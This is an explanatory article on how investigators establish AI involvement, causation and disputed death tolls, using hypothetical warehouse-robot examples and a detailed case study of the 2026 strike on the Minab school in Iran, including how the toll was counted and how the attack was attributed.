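# How to Establish What Happened After an Alleged AI-Caused Harm When the Death Toll Is Disputed

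## What an investigator has to establish

The claim that "an AI system killed N people" appears in news reports, lawsuits and official statements about events as different as air strikes, car crashes and suicides. UN missions, military commands, courts, safety regulators and journalists all investigate such claims, with different powers and for different purposes. The sentence reads like a single statement of fact, but an investigator has to answer five questions before accepting it:

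1. Did the event happen?
2. What was the toll, meaning the number of people killed or injured in a defined event or period, under a stated rule for who counts?
3. Who acted?
4. Was an AI component in use?
5. Did that component contribute to the harm?

The UN human rights office gives its investigators a partly similar list. *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions*, a UN handbook for people who investigate alleged abuses, starts its analysis with whether the events took place and treats root causes and accountability as separate matters. The two questions about AI add to this older kind of inquiry.

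A claim that AI caused harm can be partly true and still false as a whole. Suppose a union announces that an AI robot has injured seven people in a warehouse, and security cameras confirm that a rack of shelving collapsed there. The claim could still be false in at least four ways, each leaving one more part of it true than the last. The count may be wrong, since the company's first-aid book has only four names in it. Or seven people were hurt, but a forklift driver knocked the rack over and the robot was nowhere near. Or the robot did knock it over, but it has no trained model and follows a magnetic strip in the floor under rules that an engineer wrote by hand. Or the robot does have a model, trained to recognise people, but it hit the rack because a wheel bearing seized, which the model could not have caused or prevented.

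Now suppose that the other three people went to their own doctors the next day with back pain. The union counts them, but the company counts only people its first-aiders treated on the spot. The union and the company disagree about a counting rule, and settling it would not change what the robot's log shows about the wheel. Sometimes the count does depend on the cause. If the three had been working two aisles away, an investigator would have to decide what hurt them before deciding whether to count them. But names and medical records are separate evidence from logs and wreckage, so a poor count is not in itself a reason to distrust a good log.

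### Involvement and contribution

An AI component is the part of a larger system whose output comes from a trained model, as distinct from the system's databases, ordinary software and human users. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an online copy of part of the European Union's AI Act, defines an AI system more broadly, as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or recommendations. This definition is good enough for deciding which products the law covers but too broad for tracing a cause. For example, a hospital's triage program may combine a model that scores patients with a database of old test results, and a wrong score can come from either.

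Some AI components control a machine directly. Others are part of a decision-support system, which is software that ranks, recommends or summarises for a person who formally makes the decision. How much judgement that person exercises varies widely. A doctor who reads the scan before looking at the program's score exercises more than a clerk who approves two hundred recommendations an hour.

AI involvement means that an AI component was in use somewhere in the chain of events, whether or not it changed the outcome. Causal contribution is the difference the component made to whether the harm occurred or how large it was. In the case of the robot with the seized bearing, AI was involved but did not contribute to the harm. Contribution is harder to establish for a decision-support system, because a purchase contract or a screenshot may prove that staff had the software but would not show whether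 anyone acted on its output.

Some official schemes already separate the harm from the AI's role in it. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis separately, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) reserves the term "AI incident" for events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, so an event in which an AI system was merely present in the background would not qualify.

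### Tests of causation

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test. The investigator asks whether the harm would still have occurred if the factor under examination had been absent and everything else had been the same. If it would not, the factor was a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law.

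Suppose a warehouse robot is moving at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. Its vision model fails to recognise a worker who steps into the aisle. If the worker was 3 metres ahead, a robot that recognised them would have stopped a metre short, so the model's failure was a but-for cause of the collision. If the worker was 1 metre ahead, the robot would have hit them anyway.

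The European Commission has proposed much the same test for AI. Its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), on the duty to report serious incidents, counts a malfunction as a cause if the harm, in the particular form it took, would not or probably would not have occurred without it. The malfunction may cause harm through a human decision. In one of the Commission's examples, a faulty analysis of a medical image leads a physician to the wrong treatment. The draft would exclude incidents due to unexpected errors by users. This looks more like a rule about responsibility than a finding about causes, since a user's error and a model's error can both be necessary for the same injury. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft, and the duty to report does not take effect until 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

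The test requires a judgement about something that never happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a sailor who drowns after someone has destroyed the tug's life preserver. An investigator would have to judge whether anyone would have thought to throw it, and thrown it far enough. The investigator must also decide what to put in place of whatever is removed. The answer about the worker 3 metres ahead assumes the replacement is a model that works. If it is an older robot with no camera, the collision happens anyway, and if it is a human driver, the result depends on the driver. Investigators who compare an AI component with different alternatives can agree on every recorded fact and still disagree about its contribution, so a finding is of little use unless it names the alternative.

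The but-for test fails more seriously when either of two factors would have been enough to cause the harm. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The test implies that neither fire caused the damage, a conclusion judges have found absurd. Software can create the same problem. For example, a shelf might collapse under any load above 500 kilograms, and a stock-placement model might direct 600 kilograms to it at the same moment that a worker adds 600 from another delivery.

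| Load from the model's instruction | Load from the worker | Total | Does the shelf fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 kg | 600 kg | 1,200 kg | Yes |
| 0 | 600 kg | 600 kg | Yes |
| 600 kg | 0 | 600 kg | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

*The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts how the legal scholar Richard Wright, building on work by Hart and Honoré and by Mackie, proposed a test in 1985 that handles such cases. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The investigator first finds a set of conditions that were actually present and together sufficient for the harm, then removes the factor in question. If the remaining conditions are no longer sufficient, the factor was a cause, even though another set would have done the same damage. Here the shelf's weakness and the model's 600 kilograms form a sufficient set. Without the 600 kilograms, only a weak,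 empty shelf remains, so the model's instruction was a cause. By the same reasoning, the worker's load was a cause too. The test also works for three loads of 300 kilograms, where any two would bring the shelf down and no single one is necessary.

Timing changes the result. If the model's load broke the shelf at 14:00 and the worker arrived at 14:05, only the model's load was a cause, because the shelf was already broken. This matters when the operator of a decision-support system argues that a human would have made the same choice anyway. If that is true, the system made little difference to the outcome, but it may still have helped cause it. The investigator would then have two findings to publish, that the system was part of a set of conditions sufficient to cause the harm and that the harm would probably have occurred without it.

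NESS has its own weakness, because its user has to know which conditions are sufficient for which outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia classes it among the theories that reduce particular causes to general causal laws. An engineer can calculate how much weight a shelf will bear, but nobody can calculate in the same way whether a recommendation on a screen and a hurried supervisor are together sufficient for an approval.

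A model can also contribute to a harm by making it worse. The robot would have hit the worker 1 metre ahead even if it had braked, but braking would have slowed it to about 1.4 metres per second and halved the energy of the impact, so the model's failure might account for a broken hip instead of a bruise. Across many people, an investigator may be able to count the added injuries without being able to identify them. Suppose that a warehouse had 50 injuries in the year before a model began to set the pace of work and 80 in the year after, and that nothing else changed. The investigator could be confident that the model added 30 injuries, but the chance that it made the difference for a randomly chosen worker among the 80 injured is only 30 in 80, or 37.5 per cent. Some courts avoid this difficulty by asking only whether the harm would have been less likely without the act, which is easier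 to prove but establishes less.

### Standards of proof

A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before an investigator states something as a finding. UN commissions and missions have most commonly used "reasonable suspicion" or "reasonable grounds to believe", according to the United Nations handbook, and less often a balance of probabilities. The commission on North Korea, set up in 2013, took "reasonable grounds" to require a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe that an incident had occurred. The UN attaches no percentage to this standard, but lawyers generally rank it below "more likely than not". The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), on Iran, applied the standard and used "reportedly" for early figures, such as the deaths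 in the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab.

Civil courts decide whether a claim is more likely true than not. The US military uses the same words when it assesses civilian casualties. Under the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), an instruction to all its commands, the standard is met if there is reason to believe that a US operation killed or injured civilians and the other available information gives no greater reason to believe otherwise. A fairly thin report can therefore be enough if no other information contradicts it, and a command does not need to examine imagery first. If the evidence does not support a single number, the command may give a lower and an upper bound. A finding of civilian harm does not by itself indicate a violation of the law of war or other misconduct.

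It is unclear how far commands still follow the instruction. The DoW Inspector General (2026), the watchdog of what is now the Department of War, found that parts of the department had stopped funding the programme's data platform and had lost or reassigned many of its staff. It also found that the department might not be complying with its own policy. A Department of War (2026) memo from June still lists the instruction among its references. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) raises the prospect of a partial restoration.

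Criminal courts convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. As Aksenova and Bergsmo point out, international criminal trials deal strictly with the responsibility of individuals, whereas fact-finding missions pursue whatever objectives their mandates set. (Air accident investigators issue a "probable cause", which is a different sort of statement again.)

Two bodies can therefore read the same file and publish different findings without either having made a mistake. If the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that a technician disabled the robot's sensor, a civil court can find against the technician and a criminal court should acquit. The acquittal would not prove that the sensor was working. The bodies may also be deciding different things, such as whether a company's machine caused an injury and whether one of its managers committed a crime. The name of a standard is only a rough guide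 to how certain a body needs to be. According to the handbook, a UN mission that examined Israel's 2010 attacks on an aid flotilla adopted a balance of probabilities, but its members wanted to feel "sure of their conclusions", which sounds much closer to the criminal standard.

### Combining the answers

A claim can be unlikely even if each answer it depends on is likely. Suppose an investigator of the warehouse collapse has the following level of confidence in each answer, given that the answers above it in the table are correct.

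| Part of the claim | Confidence, given the parts above | Confidence in everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| The rack collapsed | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Seven people were injured | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| The robot knocked it over | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| An AI component was in use | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| The component contributed | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The right-hand column is the running product, which ends at 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.50, or about 0.31. Each answer is at least 50% likely to be right, but the full claim is more than twice as likely to be false as true. Raising the last confidence to 0.60 would make every answer more likely right than wrong, and the product would still be only 0.38. Lawyers call this the conjunction problem, and it matters in civil trials, where the plaintiff normally has to prove each element separately.

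The multiplication is valid only if each confidence is conditional on the earlier answers. An AI component cannot have contributed unless it was in use, so an investigator's overall confidence in contribution, 0.31, already includes the doubt about use. Multiplying that figure by 0.70 again would count that doubt twice. An investigator can make a similar error when the same evidence bears on two answers. Suppose that one log file is the only evidence both that the robot moved and that its model was running, and that the file is 90 per cent likely to be genuine. Suppose also that both things are true if the file is genuine and both are false if it is forged. The chance that both are true is then 0.90, but an investigator who treated them as independent would multiply 0.90 by 0.90 and get 0.81.

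The later answers in the chain may not depend on the death toll at all. If the company's doctors cast doubt on the three late cases and confidence in the figure of seven falls from 0.95 to 0.40, confidence in the union's full claim drops to 0.13. Confidence in the narrower claim that the rack fell, that the robot knocked it over and that an AI component contributed stays at 0.33, because that claim doesn't include the toll.

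## Counting the dead at the Minab school

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air war on Iran, missiles destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in the southern province of Hormozgan. The school taught boys and girls on separate floors. It stood next to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), to which the building had once belonged. Staff had heard that the war had begun and were phoning parents to collect their children. Human Rights Watch (2026) places the attack between 10:23, when a satellite image shows the school intact, and 11:47, when the first video appeared online. Witnesses and officials describe two or three missiles, and US forces most probably fired them. Even critics of the Iranian government accept that the strike killed children, but it took months to establish how many people died, and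 the number is still slightly uncertain.

### The rise to 168

State media first reported five dead on the day of the strike, then raised the figure to 24, 40, 53, 65 and 85, according to *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026), a statement the human rights organisation Hengaw issued the next evening. By the night of 28 February officials were giving 108, which IntelliNews' *US missiles kill 108 children in strike on school in Iran* (2026) attributes to the Minab prosecutor. A resident of the town later told the Associated Press (2026) that doctors at the local hospital had also estimated at least 108 bodies and had warned that this was probably too low. The prosecutor may just have been repeating the hospital's count.

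Officials gave at least four more death tolls on 1 March. The prosecutor announced that 148 students had died and, by evening, 165. An education ministry official put the toll at 149 students, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian deaths in war. Eghtesad Online's *Death Toll from Attack on Minab School Rises to 155* (2026), published half an hour before midnight, reported that the governor of Minab County put the toll at 155 people and said workers were still clearing rubble around the clock.

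State media had settled on 168 deaths by the mass funeral on 3 March, and foreign organisations adopted the number. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* (2026), published on 16 March, gave 168 dead. Sara Hossain, who chairs the UN fact-finding mission on Iran, put the toll at more than 168 in remarks included in GICJ's *Crimes Against Humanity and the Human Rights Impact of External Military Strikes*. Some reports gave higher figures, including one by the investigative group Bellingcat, which wrote on 8 March that 175 people had reportedly died. The origin of that figure is unclear.

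The names came out more slowly than the totals. On 2 March news outlets circulated a list of 57 names from the governor's office, and the birth dates on it indicated that at least 48 were children. Human Rights Watch matched some of these names to photographs, caskets and body bags. It then found 25 more names, including those of at least 15 children, in a list from Iran's gymnastics federation and in state media pictures of the funerals. A week after the strike, outside researchers had 82 names for a reported toll of 168, which Human Rights Watch said it could not verify.

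### The cut to 156

On 9 April the Turkish agency Anadolu reported that Ebrahim Taheri, the Minab prosecutor who had announced 165 deaths, now put the final toll at 156 after "detailed investigations". He said the authorities had identified 155 of the dead. Later that month state television published a breakdown that added up to 155, as Dawn's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155* (2026) reported.

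By 1 July Airwars had named 157 dead, 123 of them children, and put the full toll at between 157 and 168. The UN mission reported on the strike again on 14 September, but news accounts of its toll differ. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (YAC News, 2026) gives "at least 156". *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives both the prosecutor's count of 156 and a count of 157 by "independent investigators", including 123 children, fifteen of them aged six. Airwars' list has the same totals, including the fifteen six-year-olds, so the UN figure of 157 probably comes from Airwars and should not count as a second confirmation.

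People kept using the old figure of 168 after it was revised. Iran's footballers arrived at the World Cup two months later with "#168" pins on their jackets, and the Iranian delegation that negotiated over a pause in the war called itself "Minab 168". By contrast, the copy of Amnesty International's March statement on its main site now gives 156. A reader who cites the statement by its original date would therefore credit Amnesty with a figure that nobody had published at the time.

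No Iranian official appears to have explained why the toll fell by twelve. The breakdowns offer some clues.

| Source | Children | School staff | Parents | Others | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mizan, the judiciary's news agency, 3 March | 120 (66 boys, 54 girls) | 26 | 4 | None | 150 |
| Minab prosecutor, 9 April | 120 (73 boys, 47 girls) | 26 | 7 | Driver, pharmacy technician, unborn child | 156 |
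| State television, 28 April | 120 (73 boys, 47 girls) | 26 | 7 | Driver, pharmacy technician | 155 |
| Airwars, October | 123 | 26 | 7 | Pharmacy technician | 157 |

Mizan announced "at least 110" children, but its figures for boys and girls add up to 120. A handwritten list from the governor, printed in a newspaper the same day, had 44 boys and 76 girls, also 120. Officials were evidently unsure which children were boys and which were girls, but their total for children did not change between the first week and the final count. None of these breakdowns reached 168. On 3 March the categories accounted for 150 people, leaving 18 deaths undescribed. By April the categories accounted for 156 people, and no deaths were left undescribed.

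### Why the figures moved

The toll rose because, until recovery teams finished, each total counted only the bodies found so far. The teams took three days to bring the victims out, according to Mohammadi's article *The Children of Minab* in the Iranian newspaper Sharq Daily.

The state of the bodies could have made the count too high or too low. A spokesman for the Iranian parliament's health commission said that about 40 per cent of the dead were unidentifiable at first. A tally of bags would be too high if rescuers put one child's remains into several bags, and too low if they put two children's remains into one. Mohammadi reports that relatives of Razieh Zamani, a teacher, believed that a piece of thigh might be hers, but forensic specialists in Bandar Abbas thought it most likely came from a sixth-grade boy. Her brother said that officials had kept the unmatched remains for two weeks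 and then buried them together in nearly 50 covers. He doubted that anyone had taken DNA samples from them first.

Identification continued throughout this period. Around 2 March the education department said it had fully identified 99 of 168 victims, which fits the spokesman's 40 per cent. On 3 March the province's chief justice said that 140 bodies had been identified and 25 had not, according to Dawn's *Iran holds funeral of 165 children killed in US, Israeli attack*. If the 140 were right, and 155 people had died apart from the unborn child, then the 25 unidentified "bodies" must have been the remains of about 15 people. DNA tests that matched scattered remains to one another would produce a fall of about this size. This is the most likely explanation for most of the drop, but it is still a guess.

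In July the town held a funeral for 34 victims whose remains took months of DNA work to identify, according to IRNA's *Newly identified remains of Minab school massacre victims laid to rest* (2026). The state agency did not say whether any of the 34 were new to the list of the dead. Taheri had said in April that the authorities had identified and buried everyone but one boy, so most of the July burials were probably for further remains of people already listed.

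Changing categories added to the confusion. The prosecutor first described the 165 dead as students, and later said they included staff and parents. By mid-March Reuters was reporting Iran's claim that 168 children had died, although Iran's own breakdowns listed about 120 children. Mohammadi's article reports 45 dead teachers, while every official breakdown lists 26. Duplicate names can also inflate a list, especially when clerks copy it by hand and foreign researchers then transliterate it, but no source documents a duplicate in the count of 168.

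### How Airwars counted

Airwars set out to compile a named list, which identifies each casualty individually. Its researchers had no access to Minab. They reviewed 225 sources, including news reports, interviews with parents, statements from sports organisations and families' social media posts, and recorded each victim's age, role and relatives.

They then rebuilt family trees. In one group of six, a six-year-old girl died with her mother, who was the school's vice principal, and an aunt who taught there. Two of the aunt's nephews and a cousin of one nephew also died. The trees help catch a child listed twice under different spellings, because both entries will have the same parents or siblings. They can also separate children who share a name. For example, the list has three nine-year-olds called Mohammad Taha, all with different surnames, and two of them have different fathers listed.

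When an official names a victim, Airwars researchers look for an independent source for the same person, and they leave the name out of their minimum count until they find one. They matched 152 of the prosecutor's 156 victims this way. They found only one source each for a 12-year-old girl and a nine-year-old boy, so those two appear on the published list but do not count towards the minimum.

Airwars publishes a minimum and a maximum toll, the lowest and highest that the evidence supports, instead of a single figure. It counts an unnamed victim only in the maximum, because the same person may already be on the list under a name. This rule kept Airwars from counting two boys twice in the minimum. They were the brother and cousin of Hoda, a badly injured girl, and Airwars added them only to the maximum because it did not at first know their names. It later learned that they were Mohammad and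 Ahmad Soltani, both already on its list. In a correction on 10 July, Airwars recorded this and noted that the minimum had not changed.

The upper figure of 168 has weaker support. It matches the old state media toll, and Airwars lists only 160 of the dead individually. These are the 157, the two single-source children and an unnamed driver. Airwars gives no name, age or occupation for the other eight.

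Airwars also grades each incident. It rates the strike as "likely" and the civilian harm as "fair", although 157 dead have been named, because the grades reflect who carried out the attack. Unnamed US officials had pointed to US responsibility, but the government had not formally admitted it. Airwars would change the strike's status to "declared" if the government or military acknowledged it. Denials and accusations by states do not affect the grade.

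The Airwars record also contains a second minimum of 152 deaths, including 117 children. This figure, at the end of the passage comparing Airwars' findings with the prosecutor's list, is almost certainly left over from an earlier version. The same passage also excludes the driver from the minimum and then includes him. Airwars had reached 157 by 1 July, presumably by finding children who were not on the prosecutor's list, but the change does not appear in its dated corrections, which start on 10 July.

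The minimum of 157 may be slightly too high. The list has an eight-year-old Amirali Jadavi and an Amir Ali Jadavi of unknown age, whose surnames in Persian differ only in the order of two letters. The list also has two seven-year-olds, Amir-Ghasem Zaeri and Amir Ghasemzaei, whose names in Persian are almost the same. Elsewhere in the record, Airwars groups the dead children by age, and those groups contain 121 names, leaving out only one from each pair. These may be four different boys, and Airwars clearly treats the second Jadavi as a separate child, whose family recovered only a shoe. If each pair is one boy, the minimum falls to 155. When Airwars added the second Jadavi on 10 September, it left its minimum at 157 and gave no reason in its note of that date.

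The prosecutor and Airwars also disagree by more than the one-death gap between their totals of 156 and 157. They agree on the 26 staff, the seven parents and the technician. The prosecutor adds 120 children, a driver and an unborn child, whereas Airwars adds 123 children and nobody else. The totals are close partly because these differences nearly cancel out.

### Who counts as a victim

A handful of people at Minab show what difference the counting rule makes.

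| Person | Prosecutor's 156 | State television's 155 | Airwars' minimum of 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unborn child of a teacher | Yes | No | No |
| Boy with no identified remains | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pharmacy technician at the clinic next door | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unnamed driver | Yes | Yes | No |

Zohreh Shahriyari, a teacher, was six months pregnant when she died. The prosecutor and the newspaper Etemad Online (2026) counted the unborn child as a separate victim. State television did not, which explains the entire difference between its figure and the prosecutor's. Airwars notes the pregnancy in the mother's entry but does not add a separate entry for the child. Each choice is defensible, but an investigator who combined figures from different sources without checking how each treated the pregnancy could count one too many or one too few.

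The number 155 has had three meanings at Minab. On 1 March, the governor used it for the victims found so far. In April, the prosecutor used it for the dead who had been identified, out of 156. State television used it for the total without the unborn child. Someone who saw only the three headlines might think the sources agreed.

Makan Nasiri, a first-grader, is the boy the prosecutor could not identify. His father and uncle examined all the bodies in the morgue without finding him, and DNA tests matched no remains to him. Searchers recovered a blue sweater and a shoe. He is officially missing, but the prosecutor and Airwars both count him among the dead. The evidence for his death is that he was at school, the building collapsed and no one has seen him since. A rule that required a body would exclude him, and in mid-March it would also have excluded Razieh Zamani and another boy, whom the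 authorities had not yet found. A toll counted this way would rise as laboratories worked through their samples, long after the last death.

Whether to count the technician, Edris Gharibzadeh, depends on how the event is defined. He worked at a clinic that belonged to the IRGC navy's medical command, and Human Rights Watch found that the clinic's roof was hit separately. A count of people killed by the missiles that struck the school might therefore exclude him, while a count for the attack on the whole compound would include him but would also have to include anyone who died in the other buildings. Human Rights Watch had no information about any such deaths. The usual tolls cover only the school and the clinic, which is reasonable as long as whoever reports the figure explains what it covers.

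The period that the toll should cover is less clear. One mother told Mohammadi that a third missile landed near the school at about three in the afternoon and killed parents searching the rubble. Other witnesses say that parents died in the second explosion, minutes after the first. The official number of dead parents rose from four in March to seven in April, and if the mother is right, some of them died hours after the children. All the published tolls seem to cover the day as one event.

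Airwars found references to a bus or taxi driver who died but could not learn his name, so it left him out of the minimum in case he was already on the list, perhaps as one of the fathers. The prosecutor listed him separately from the seven parents, so the minimum probably omits his death. A minimum is supposed to err on the low side, so investigators should not quote it as a best estimate.

### The case for distrust

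Iranian journalists and rights groups outside the government's control had good reasons to doubt the early figures. Iran's internet traffic fell by 98 per cent on the day of the strike, and Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International could not speak directly to any witness or bereaved relative. The government also controlled access to the dead and was using them for propaganda. According to a Minab resident who spoke to Amnesty, officials told families they would receive their children's remains only after a mass state funeral with Shia prayers, although some of the families were Sunni.

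Eikdar (2026) set out the doubts in *What Happened at the Bombed School in Minab?*, published by the news site IranWire on 5 March. The total had jumped repeatedly. The IRGC-linked agencies Fars and Tasnim had illustrated the story with AI-generated images. Officials had insisted that this was a girls' school, but many of the victims turned out to be boys. Pictures showed far fewer than a hundred graves at the cemetery and about 50 coffins at the funeral. Hengaw added that a toll of 165 students would have meant that almost none survived, since the prosecutor had said the school had 170 pupils.

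The school did have boys, in a separate section. Razieh Zamani's brother told Mohammadi that this section seemed never to have registered with the education ministry and operated under the girls' school's name. Human Rights Watch examined aerial pictures that showed at least 100 new grave sites, 83 of which workers were digging at the time, but it could not confirm that all of them were for victims of the strike. Even a perfect count of those graves would leave out children buried elsewhere, including one boy in Andimeshk, in another province, and two sisters and three other pupils in a different cemetery.

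The enrolment problem looks less serious now, though nobody has resolved it. Etemad Online reported 403 pupils, and an education ministry spokesman told NBC News there were 264. The figure of 170 may have covered only part of the school. The prosecutor's final figure of 120 dead children is possible with any of these enrolment figures, but the earlier figure of 165 was hard to believe if enrolment was 170. Hengaw was therefore right to doubt the prosecutor's earlier claim.

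The AI-generated images are poor evidence for or against the reported death toll. Airwars found what appear to be AI-generated portraits of children whose deaths it had confirmed from other sources, including one of a boy with a football and one of a girl at her desk. An agency that publishes a fake picture gives readers reason to distrust its other pictures, but the child it depicts may still have died.

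The independent naming of victims is the strongest answer to the sceptics, although it was only partly independent. Airwars checked the prosecutor's names against other sources, but many of those were Iranian news agencies, some of them state-run. The 25 names that Human Rights Watch added in March came partly from state media photographs of body bags and caskets. A determined government could have planted some of this evidence, but it would have been much harder to invent about 150 people with consistent ages, fathers and siblings, and then to supply grieving relatives for the *Los Angeles Times* and other foreign media. The prosecutor also lowered his own figure, which would be odd in a campaign to exaggerate the toll, although the footballers and negotiators did not adopt the lower figure.

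The names make a toll of around 155 very hard to doubt, but they do not show that 168 was ever correct. The sceptics' complaint about that number is still valid, because the government made it a symbol and has never published 168 names.

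## Identifying who struck the Minab school

No government admitted attacking the school in the days after the strike. Iran blamed the United States and Israel, the Israeli military told Human Rights Watch it was "not aware" of any Israeli strikes in the area, and the Pentagon said only that it was investigating. Open-source investigators, who work from publicly available material such as videos, satellite images, online posts and official statements, built a strong case that US forces fired the missiles. However, they had no access to Minab, and none of the videos they examined clearly shows the weapon that hit the school.

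Human Rights Watch verified 14 videos and photographs from the aftermath and four more from the funerals. It also reviewed about 40 public satellite images from the past 25 years and bought others taken after the attack. These showed at least eight points of impact across the site, and munitions had probably hit ten buildings directly. Some roofs had small round entry holes. This pattern means that someone aimed accurate, guided weapons at one building after another, although a stray missile could destroy a single building by accident. The researchers could not check how the IRGC was using its compound or what it stored there, and they did not name the country responsible.

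*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* gives no total for the material it is based on. Amnesty International's researchers compared satellite images from 2013 to March 2026 with videos from Telegram and X. A forensic pathologist judged from the size of a severed forearm in one video that it most likely belonged to a child. In another video, the benches and window frames of a ruined classroom matched those elsewhere in the school, so the destroyed part of the building had been in use for teaching. Amnesty International could not determine when the building had become a school or verify what type of missile hit it.

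### Saving and checking the material

Investigators save a copy of each post before they analyse anything, because posts disappear and people edit them. Amnesty's March statement, for example, now contains a death toll from April.

The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations is the closest thing to a common standard for this work. The UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 2020 as guidance that is not legally binding. Under the protocol, an investigator who collects a post should save its web address, the page as it appeared, the page's source code, and the image or video with any metadata, and should note who collected it and when. The investigator should also compute a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. One copy stays untouched as evidence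 while analysts work on another. The investigator should also keep a chain of custody, a record of who held each piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it.

For an online video, this record usually starts when an investigator downloads the file. A court can use the record to confirm that it is watching the same file that was on Telegram on 28 February, but not that the file shows Minab. Under the protocol, investigators should verify that by examining the video's source, its content and the technical features of the file.

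The next step is to look for the earliest upload. Later copies have often lost the date, caption and some of the quality. An early upload also helps date the event, which must have happened before the video was posted.

Accounts sympathetic to Israel shared a picture that supposedly showed a failed Iranian air defence missile falling on the school. Within days, investigators at Al Jazeera (2026) traced the picture to a different place. They noticed snow-covered mountains in the background, but Minab is near the coast in a hot region without snow. The landscape matched the outskirts of Zanjan, about 1,300 kilometres away. The picture was apparently real but had a false caption, so software for detecting AI-generated images would not have caught it.

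AI-generated videos of the war were also circulating, so every new clip was suspect. NPR (2026) judged a clip of a missile hitting the compound authentic, partly because fake war videos rarely contain details of a specific place unless it is famous, and often get the physics of an explosion wrong. In this clip, details such as the sign at the clinic's entrance matched the real site. That reasoning will weaken as video generators improve, since anyone can give a generator a photograph of a sign. Agreement with other evidence is harder to fake. Another video, filmed from a different position, shows the same impact, and satellite images show damage in the same place. Both videos came from Iranian state bodies, but an American company took the satellite images.

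### Establishing the place and time

To geolocate a video, an investigator picks out fixed objects in it, finds them on a satellite image, and draws a line through each pair that lines up from the camera's point of view. The camera was where the lines cross.

Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* applied this method to two videos that Iran's Foreign Ministry released in March. A wide shot, probably filmed from an electricity substation just over 2.5 kilometres away, shows at least ten missiles landing in 50 seconds. The fourth hit the area around the school, which lies about 200 metres behind a water tower in the camera's line of sight. Bellingcat could not tell whether this missile hit the school or another damaged building about 100 metres from it. A closer shot shows three Tomahawk cruise missiles hitting the clinic and two IRGC buildings at the southern end of the compound, but the school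 is out of frame. It also had added annotations and a few frames out of order. Bellingcat asked the ministry whether a longer version existed and got no reply before publication.

Several observations limit when the missiles hit.

| Local time on 28 February | Observation |
|---|---|
| 9:45 | US and Israeli strikes on Iran begin |
| 10:23 | A satellite image shows the school intact |
| 10:30 to 11:30 | Shadows in the wide shot |
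| 10:45 | Iranian officials' time for the strike on the school |
| Just after 11:30 | First reports of the strikes on social media |
| 11:47 | First video of the attack appears online |
| 13:30 to 14:30 | Shadows in a clip of one of the Tomahawk impacts |

Satellite images alone would have left a two-day gap, because the next image of the compound that Human Rights Watch cites is from 2 March. The posts reduced the gap to little more than an hour, and the shadows provided a separate check. At a given place and date, the direction of the sun depends only on the time, so the direction of a shadow indicates when a video was filmed. Over Minab on 28 February, the sun was due south at about 11:54. Shadows pointed west of north before then and east of north afterwards, and they turned by roughly 23 degrees between 10:30 and 11:30. Analysts can't measure a shadow in a distant video very precisely,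 but they can easily tell a late-morning shadow from one at two in the afternoon. A video of the smouldering school had shadows from about the same time as the wide shot, so the school was already burning when the Tomahawks in the closer shot arrived.

The exact time of the strike is still uncertain. The official time of 10:45 may be approximate, because the provincial governor said the strike came one hour into an operation that began at 9:45. A strike after 11:15 would fit the satellite image, the shadows and the posts just as well. It would also explain why the first reports appeared only after 11:30, although the internet shutdown could explain that too.

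It is also unclear whether two or three missiles hit the school. The Associated Press concluded that at least one US missile did, but could not verify the total. In Democracy Now!'s *The School That Became a Grave* (2026), Jeremy Scahill of Drop Site News, whose team interviewed survivors and rescuers, describes at least two direct hits, then more strikes a couple of hours later. *In the rubble of Minab school, 62 body parts of 32 students* (2026), from Iranian state television's English channel, Press TV, calls it a "triple-tap" strike. The shadows support a second wave in the early afternoon, but the impacts filmed in that wave were on the clinic and the IRGC buildings. Some people who count three strikes may be including that second wave. Satellite images are unlikely to settle the number, since two missiles through the same roof can leave a single pile of rubble.

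### Identifying the missile

The first good evidence about the weapon was the clip that NPR checked, which the Iranian agency Mehr published on 8 March. Amnesty International judged from the missile's distinctive wings and large squared fins that it was very likely a Tomahawk. The United States has sold Tomahawks to allies such as Britain, so the design alone does not identify who fired one. But only the United States and Israel were attacking Iran that morning, and Israel has no Tomahawks.

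The missile in the clip hit the IRGC compound, as Amnesty International pointed out, and Bellingcat puts that impact at least an hour after the strike on the school. Some news outlets read too much into the clip. The Times of Israel ran the Associated Press's *New clip further implicates US in deadly strike on Iran girls' school* with a caption that described the missile as about to strike the school. A Sky News report, carried by Coast FM as *New evidence challenges Trump claim about deadly girls school strike* (2026), presented the video as suggesting that a Tomahawk hit the school.

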